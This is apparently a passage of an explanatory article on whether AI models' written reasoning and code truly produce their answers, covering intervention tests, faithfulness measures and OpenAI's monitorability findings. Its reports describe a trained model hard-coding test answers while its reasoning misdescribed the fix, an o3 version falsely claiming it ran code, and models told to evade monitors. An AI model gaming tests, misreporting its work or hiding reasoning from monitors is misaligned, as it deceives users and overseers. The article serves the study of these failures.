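### Handing the last step to a tool

Somov and colleagues then repeated the test on eight models with a tool that applied the rule C. For example, after filling in a rubric, the model had to pass its true and false values to a scoring tool, whose result became the decision. In most combinations of model and task, the gap fell below three points. The main exceptions were small models that had trouble writing correct tool calls. In the grading task, the gap was still 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 points for Falcon-3 3B.

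Part of this improvement follows from the design, because the model no longer writes a decision that could contradict the record. It only has to copy the edited record into the tool call. The experiment confirms that most of these models can do that, which is useful for anyone who wants a person's corrections to a checklist to affect the decision. It doesn't show that models become more likely to follow a record when they have a tool but still write the final answer themselves.

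Somov and colleagues infer that much of the original gap came from difficulty in applying the rule, such as adding up a score. That may be right for the rubric, but the tool experiment can't establish it. The tool removes both the calculation and the opportunity to bypass the record, so the gap would close whichever had caused it. For the program traces, the researchers favour the explanation that capable models had bypassed the record and computed the answer from the function.

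Making the answers depend on the record did not make the models more accurate. Moving from the ordinary method to the tool changed the average accuracy of all twelve from 28 to 29 per cent in grading, but lowered it from 59 to 50 per cent in fact-checking, from 49 to 28 per cent on the tables and from 40 to 30 per cent on the programs. The tool applies its rule even when the record is wrong, while a model that writes its own decision can sometimes still get the right answer from the question.

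None of these are mathematics problems, and the models wrote short structured records, with the Qwen models' long reasoning mode switched off. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a current reasoning model would follow an edited proof. The distinction between a step that agrees with an answer and a step that the answer depends on still applies to mathematics.

### Reasoning as a route for information

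An edit tests one step at a time, and the researcher has to know what the edit implies. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look for a more general description. They write P for the prompt, which contains the problem, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning, the information that settles the answer travels from P through C to A. A model can also take a shortcut straight from P to A, and the text in between may look just as convincing. They set three conditions for a faithful trace:

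- *Sufficiency* means that the reasoning determines the answer. In symbols, the entropy H(A | C), which measures the uncertainty about A that remains once C is known, is low. It is 0 if the reasoning leaves one possible answer and 1 bit if it leaves two equally likely ones.
- *Completeness* means that the prompt adds nothing about the answer once the reasoning is known. In symbols, I(P; A | C), the information that P still gives about A when C is known, is close to 0.
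- *Necessity* means that the answer depends causally on the reasoning, so changing C changes A.

A trace that says only "after some algebra, the answer follows" is not sufficient. A trace is not complete if it leaves out something that influenced the answer, for example if the prompt mentions that a professor guessed 880 and the model adopts 880 without mentioning the professor.

Necessity is the hardest condition to check. Suppose a student copied an answer from the back of the textbook and then wrote a correct derivation. The derivation determines the answer, and a reader who has it learns nothing more about the answer from the question. It can therefore meet the first two conditions, but changing a line of it would not have changed the copied answer. Jia and colleagues point out that reading a transcript cannot establish necessity, which requires an intervention.

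They estimate completeness and necessity from inside the model, by measuring how strongly the answer responds to tiny changes in the prompt and in the reasoning. They describe these measures as diagnostics rather than definitive causal tests. To validate them, they compared two models on questions where a planted hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3 per cent. By the new measures, Qwen was also more faithful, while an alternative measure of necessity gave the reverse order. This is weak validation because a useless measure would rank two models correctly half the time.

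Their account also suggests how training can create a shortcut. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with an ordinary outcome reward and no hints, then tested it on problems with a wrong hint added. As training went on, the model became less likely to mention the hint when it followed it. A second version, in which only the reasoning tokens contributed directly to the updates, followed wrong hints about as often but usually mentioned them. Its accuracy on problems without hints was about the same as the first version's.

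### Three ways around a program

When a solution contains code, the model can bypass the program in several ways to reach its answer, and each requires a different test.

| What the model did | What to change | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the answer into the program | The problem's data in the program | The output |
| Ignored the program's output | The output | The final answer |
| Ran the program after settling on an answer | Whether the program runs at all | The final answer |

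**Hard-coded answers.** A program can define every quantity in the problem and then print 890 without computing it. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, looked for this in 2,000 solutions to scheduling and logic puzzles by three reasoning models. They had instructed the models to leave the solving to the program. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 47 printed an answer they did not compute. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40 of the 47, all for puzzles about planning a day of meetings in different places.

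Hard-coding the answer is rare in this sample, but it removes the benefit of using a program. When the prose answer was wrong, none of the 19 hard-coded programs gave a correct result, while programs that did their own search were right 32 per cent of the time. When the prose answer was right, all 26 hard-coded programs passed the output check, so final-answer accuracy could not show which programs had done a real search.

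Training can make hard-coding much more common. Jia and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to repair faulty programs and rewarded it for passing a set of tests it could see. The model learned to write a table that matched each test's input to the expected result. It soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32 per cent of the hidden ones. The table was plain to see in the code, but the model's reasoning almost never mentioned it and misleadingly described ordinary faults instead, such as a failure to handle empty input.

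**Ignored output.** *When to Trust Tools?* includes a problem about the smallest distance a from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9, where the task is to find a². If u = x², the squared distance is

u + (u/2 − 9)² = u²/4 − 8u + 81,

which is smallest at u = 16 and gives 17. The program returned 17, but the model had reached 18 in prose and answered 18. That is the squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the x-axis, which are close to the origin but not the closest.

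The study used a model judge to look for such conflicts in more than 32,000 solutions by models trained to use Python. Among solutions with wrong answers, 40 to 60 per cent contained a contradiction between the prose and the program's output, and in more than half of those conflicts the model kept its own result. For every combination of four models and four problem sets, at least 15 per cent of the errors were like the case above, where the model overrode a correct output. These figures cover only wrong answers, so they don't measure how often a model was right to reject a faulty program's output.

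The researchers then used software to interrupt the model after each program, with an instruction to accept the result if the model had written the code with high confidence and to reconsider otherwise. This raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points in eight models, which suggests that models get some problems wrong because they ignore program output. Some of the gain may have come from the instruction to reconsider.

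Always accepting the output would be no better, because the model would pass an intervention test perfectly but repeat every error the program made. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) examines this fault, in which a model trusts a tool that it should doubt. One of its instructions for mathematics problems tells the model to compare the Python result with anything it can derive independently.

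A model may work out the answer in prose and only then write a program, which serves as a check. Amonkar and colleagues found that models did some of the solving in prose before the program in 85 per cent of cases, and reached a complete answer there in 77 per cent. Most of the programs then searched for the answer from scratch. When the prose and one of these programs both gave a complete answer, the answers were identical 88 per cent of the time.

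In that study, the program's output counted as the answer, so the program caused it. But the model had usually already reached the same answer in its prose. Editing the program would change the final answer, while deleting it and using the answer in the prose usually would not. The two tests give different results because either the prose or the program would have been enough to produce the answer.

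Agreement between the prose and the program is also weaker evidence than it looks. In 84 cases the prose had a wrong answer and the program searched independently, and 37 of those programs printed the same wrong answer. The model may have built the same misunderstanding of the puzzle into both. The model judge may also have missed some answers that the programs had taken from the prose.

Earlier comparisons found that some models use Python mainly for checking in mathematics too. Even a late check can affect the reasoning. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes models that form a conjecture, test it with a short program and revise their approach based on the result. Whether a particular check was part of the reasoning depends on what the model would have done if the check had failed. The transcript of a successful check doesn't show this, but a researcher could find out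 by replacing the output with one that contradicts the model's conjecture.

Amonkar and colleagues found a way to keep the answer out of the prose. They replaced the times, durations and places in a puzzle with names such as T1 and D1, and supplied the real values only when the program ran. Without those values, the model could not work out an answer to hard-code. Solving in the prose fell by 97 per cent, from 2,820 tokens per problem to 78, and accuracy did not fall. A warning in the prompt had reduced the solving by only about a quarter. The researchers tested the method with two models on two kinds of scheduling puzzle, where the values are easy to separate from the structure.

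Some mathematics problems would allow the same treatment. The 1986 problem could ask for the largest n such that n + b divides n³ + a, with a and b hidden until the program runs. Remembering the answer 890 would then be useless, and a loop that stops at 999 might fail too. For a = 100 and b = 11, the only solution is n = 1220, which the loop would never reach. A program based on the algebra would find it by using the fact that n + b must divide b³ − a, which is 1231 here.

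### Faithful without a reason, valid after the fact

If a model writes "I remember that the answer is 890" and answers 890, its explanation may faithfully describe how it got the answer, but gives the reader no reason to believe the answer is correct.

When a model gets 890 from a loop and writes the proof afterwards, the answer does not depend on the proof. Changing 900 to 800 in the proof would not change what the loop had already printed. A transcript can therefore be faithful to how the model got its answer without justifying that answer, and it can also contain a valid proof that was written only after the model had the answer.

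## What an observer can learn from a transcript that contains code

An intervention test alters a step and has the model continue from there, so a researcher needs access to the model to run one. Most readers have only the transcript, and many see only the final write-up, so what they can learn depends on which parts they have.

### One solution, part by part

Gemini 2.5 Flash's solution to the six-integer problem, where the products of two pairs must add up to the product of the third, is short enough to take apart. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues print what the model wrote about its Python script, but not the script or its raw output. A script for the same job could look like this:

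```
from itertools import permutations

for n in range(1, 101):
    if any(a*b + c*d == e*f
           for a, b, c, d, e, f in permutations(range(n, n + 6))):
        print(n)
```

The program prints 1, 2 and 6, the smallest numbers in the three sets that Gemini found. The table uses it in place of the missing program.

| Part of the transcript | How a reader can check it | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
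| Algebra for the case where the two largest numbers form the third pair | Redo it by hand | In that case, only n = 6 works |
| The program | Read it and run it | The search covers every pairing for n from 1 to 100 |
| The output: 1, 2 and 6 | Run the program again and compare | No other n up to 100 works |
| The statement that the script explored all 15 pairings for each n | Compare it with the program | The model described its code correctly, if the two match |
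| The statement that this "strongly suggests" there are no other solutions | Judge the argument | Nothing certain about n above 100 |
| The final list of three sets | Multiply out the products | Each set works |

The program and its output are the easiest parts to check, because anyone can run the code again without trusting the model. The output may differ if the program uses random numbers, has a time limit or depends on variables from an earlier program. A reader who changes 101 to 10,001 would get the same three numbers, but rerunning the program can't supply the missing bound on n.

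A user who sees only the final list can confirm that each set works, but cannot tell that a program found two of the three sets or that the search stopped at some point.

### What moves out of sight

Suppose the log shows that the search stopped at 100. The program would be the same whether the model had a proof that no larger n works or just picked a round number.

It is also hard to tell from a transcript why a model chose its method. Gemini switched from algebra to a script partway through, although algebra would have worked for the remaining cases too. The only stated reason was to make sure there were no other solutions, which explains why the model checked the remaining cases but not why it checked them by search.

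Claude Opus 4's solution to the problem about overdetermined sets contains plenty of prose, but most of the prose in the printed extract is about the programming. The model wrote that its logic was working, that its search strategy wasn't, and that its implementation had issues. Later it wrote, "Great! Now I'm getting somewhere." The extract doesn't show how the model got its formula, 2ⁿ⁻¹ − n. The programs would show what the model had tried, but they might not contain a reason for the formula either.

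A reader can't tell from o4-mini's solution to the lame-king problem whether a program ran. The solution lists a computer search and a hand-drawn path as two ways to confirm the answer, but doesn't indicate whether the model tried either. The printed text includes only six of the path's 42 moves, so nobody can check the other 36. With a complete log, a reader could see whether a search ran and, if so, what it found.

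These models mentioned a computation, but Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that GPT-5 tended to switch to code output without the telltale phrases that weaker models used. A log contains the program whether or not the prose mentions it.

### Reports of code that never ran

Prose can also describe a program that doesn't exist. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model often claimed to have run Python, though it had no code tool in these tests. In one conversation, it gave the user a large number and said it had tested the number and found it to be prime. When the user said the number wasn't prime, the model blamed a copying mistake. In another conversation, it claimed to have run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

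One explanation Transluce suggested is that the software discards the model's hidden reasoning after each reply. If the user then asks how the model got a number, the model has no record of that reasoning and may make up a plausible account. Asking a model how it reached an answer is therefore a poor substitute for keeping the transcript.

The problem had become less common by September 2026 but persisted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of how often models mislead the user at the end of a coding task, for instance by falsely reporting that they had completed an action or verified a result. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as the newer GPT-6 Astra. In another test, models were given a task that normally required a search tool, but without the tool, and Sol failed to admit that it was missing ten times as often as Astra.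 Neither test was about mathematics, and the results don't show how common such claims are in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without its usual instructions against it.

A log can settle whether code ran because the sandbox records the code and result whenever a program runs, and makes no entry when nothing runs. A model can write "I checked this in Python" whether or not it ran any code. It can even write out invented program output, as one of Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuned models did.

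The log has to be complete, and the model must not be able to edit it. Without a log, a user can only check the result. A computer can easily test whether a number is prime, but even if the number is prime, the model may not have tested it.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Written reasoning may be better evidence when the model can't do without it, as Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, summarise this argument as the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well.

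Nwadike and colleagues give a structural reason why a model may need to write out its steps. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes information through a fixed number of layers for each token, which limits how much it can compute per token. In a search, each step depends on the result of the last, and the number of steps isn't known in advance. If the model writes down partial results, it can use them to continue for as long as the search requires. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, in an idealised setting, a transformer that writes t tokens can simulate any t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

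When a problem needs more computation than a model's layers can do in one pass, some of the work has to pass through the text. An observer may then be able to see that work, though the text might be hard to understand.

A model with a code interpreter can solve the 1986 AIME problem by writing a program that does hundreds of divisions in the sandbox. Without an interpreter, it would have to write out the divisions or find the algebra that makes them unnecessary. The solution with code still depends on the computation, but no longer on any prose. If the argument from necessity is right, it should now apply mainly to the program, and the prose should become less reliable as evidence of how the model got its answer. This is an inference that neither Du and colleagues nor Nwadike and colleagues test.

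An observer probably loses little information about the calculation when a model writes code instead of prose, since a program usually specifies its operations more exactly. But the transcript may omit the reasons for those operations, because the program runs without them. A strong model may also be able to choose a suitable program without writing any reasoning first.

When OpenAI tested what Astra could do with written reasoning switched off, it included tasks that required an immediate numerical answer, so that the model could not move its reasoning into tool calls or the final text.

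Researchers could test the inference directly with a method that OpenAI already uses. Some of its evaluations use tasks with only a few valid solution paths, such as mathematics problems that require certain theorems, and a second model must identify the steps the first one took. Giving the first model these problems with and without an interpreter would show whether the second model is worse at identifying the steps from the prose when the first can run code.

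### Steps that look important and steps that matter

A reader may be unable to tell which parts of a model's written reasoning mattered, even when the model needs that reasoning. Du and colleagues measured this in September 2026 using solutions to mathematics problems from six standard test sets.

They stopped each solution at every step and had the model finish it 50 times from that point. The *value* at a point is the share of these continuations that reach the same final answer as the original solution, whether or not it is correct. The *advantage* of a step is the change it makes:

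advantage = value after the step − value before the step.

In one geometry solution, the model twice checked for a mistake, in very similar words. It first checked whether it had misread the problem, which did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it checked whether it had placed point A correctly and found a sign error, and its chance rose from about 52 to 94 per cent, an advantage of 0.42.

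The researchers called a step consequential if it very probably raised or lowered the value by more than 0.1. Such steps were fairly rare. Model judges that read the solutions identified them better than a simple baseline did, but scored well below the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Fine-tuning a judge for the task helped considerably on solutions with wrong answers but much less on correct ones, which is a problem for anyone who reads a correct solution to learn how the model found it.

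The model was often likely to succeed before it had written much. With thinking mode off, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, was more likely than not to reach the correct answer from every point in the solution in 24 per cent of responses. With thinking mode on, the figure was 61 per cent. Larger models also produced more such responses. Wrong answers were rarely settled so early. With thinking mode off, the consequential step in a wrong solution was often the one that stated the final answer, which suggests that the model had made up the answer at the end.

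Solutions to harder problems more often had at least one consequential step, and nearly every solution on the AIME sets had one. This fits the idea that written reasoning matters more when the model needs it.

A step with almost no advantage can still be essential to a proof. In the 1986 problem, suppose the model would derive that n + 10 must divide 900 in nearly every continuation. Writing that line then hardly changes the chance of reaching 890, so its advantage is close to zero, even though the proof requires it.

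The study used Qwen models with at most 8 billion parameters and did not compare solutions with and without code, so it can't show whether code makes the important steps easier or harder to find. But a researcher could extend the method to programs by sampling 50 continuations just before a program runs and 50 after its output appears. If 48 of the earlier continuations already end in 890, the program was probably just a check.

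### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

AI developers use other models to read their systems' reasoning and flag misbehaviour. A system's *monitorability* is how easily such a monitor can tell what the system is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter and less informative reasoning. Astra seems both less inclined and less likely to need to put its reasoning into words. With written reasoning switched off, it could complete many more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete in this mode may have grown about tenfold. When Astra did reason at length, the gap with Sol mostly closed, although it remained on a few kinds of task. The argument from necessity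 would lead us to expect these results from a model that depends less on its text.

The most worrying results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. Overall, the company found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions, and it saw no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning inside unrelated text. Still, OpenAI expects to soon have much less confidence that its current monitoring can detect many forms of misbehaviour if future models continue the trend.

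OpenAI also compared monitors given access to the model's reasoning with monitors given only its actions and outputs. In its ordinary tests, where nobody told the model to avoid detection, access to the reasoning helped substantially. Monitors given only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, but OpenAI attributes part of this improvement to flaws in the tests. It explains that a highly destructive action can be incriminating in itself, while a record of actions may not distinguish an honest mistake from deliberate underperformance. A mathematics log is similarly limited because it shows where a search stopped but not why.

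These results don't isolate the effect of code. Many of the tests involved tools, but OpenAI compared different models rather than the same model with and without an interpreter.

The public debate was partly about Astra's design. Fortune (2026) reported on its use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers more than once and can therefore do more computation before they write anything. Several safety experts worried mainly that other companies might take the technique further and build models whose reasoning humans can't read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. OpenAI found that Astra was much better than earlier models at controlling the form of its written reasoning, but is fairly confident that the architecture isn't the cause.

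### Evidence of reasoning or a record of it

Researchers disagree about how to read this kind of text. In a 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues, several of them from OpenAI, argued that monitoring a model's chain of thought is worthwhile even though it is imperfect and may not last. Incomplete reasoning can still be useful to monitor, because catching some misbehaviour is better than catching none, provided nobody treats a clean transcript as proof that nothing is wrong.

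Du and colleagues also cite a more sceptical view from Levy and colleagues (2025), who see a chain of thought as an "externalized computational state" rather than a message to a reader. When people add 47 and 38 on paper, they write a small 1 above the tens column. The 1 affects the result, but it doesn't explain how addition works, and someone who didn't know the method could easily misread it. Similarly, a model's sentences might play a role in its computation that differs from their ordinary meaning. Some may do nothing, since Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

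The sceptical view is less of a problem for code. A variable in a program is also part of a computational state, but the rules of Python determine what it does.

Du and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about the prose around a program, since even a specially trained judge often couldn't tell which steps had mattered in a correct solution. But the prose can still be useful. The reason a model gives for its search bound may not be how it chose the bound, but a reader can check the mathematics to see whether the reason is sound.
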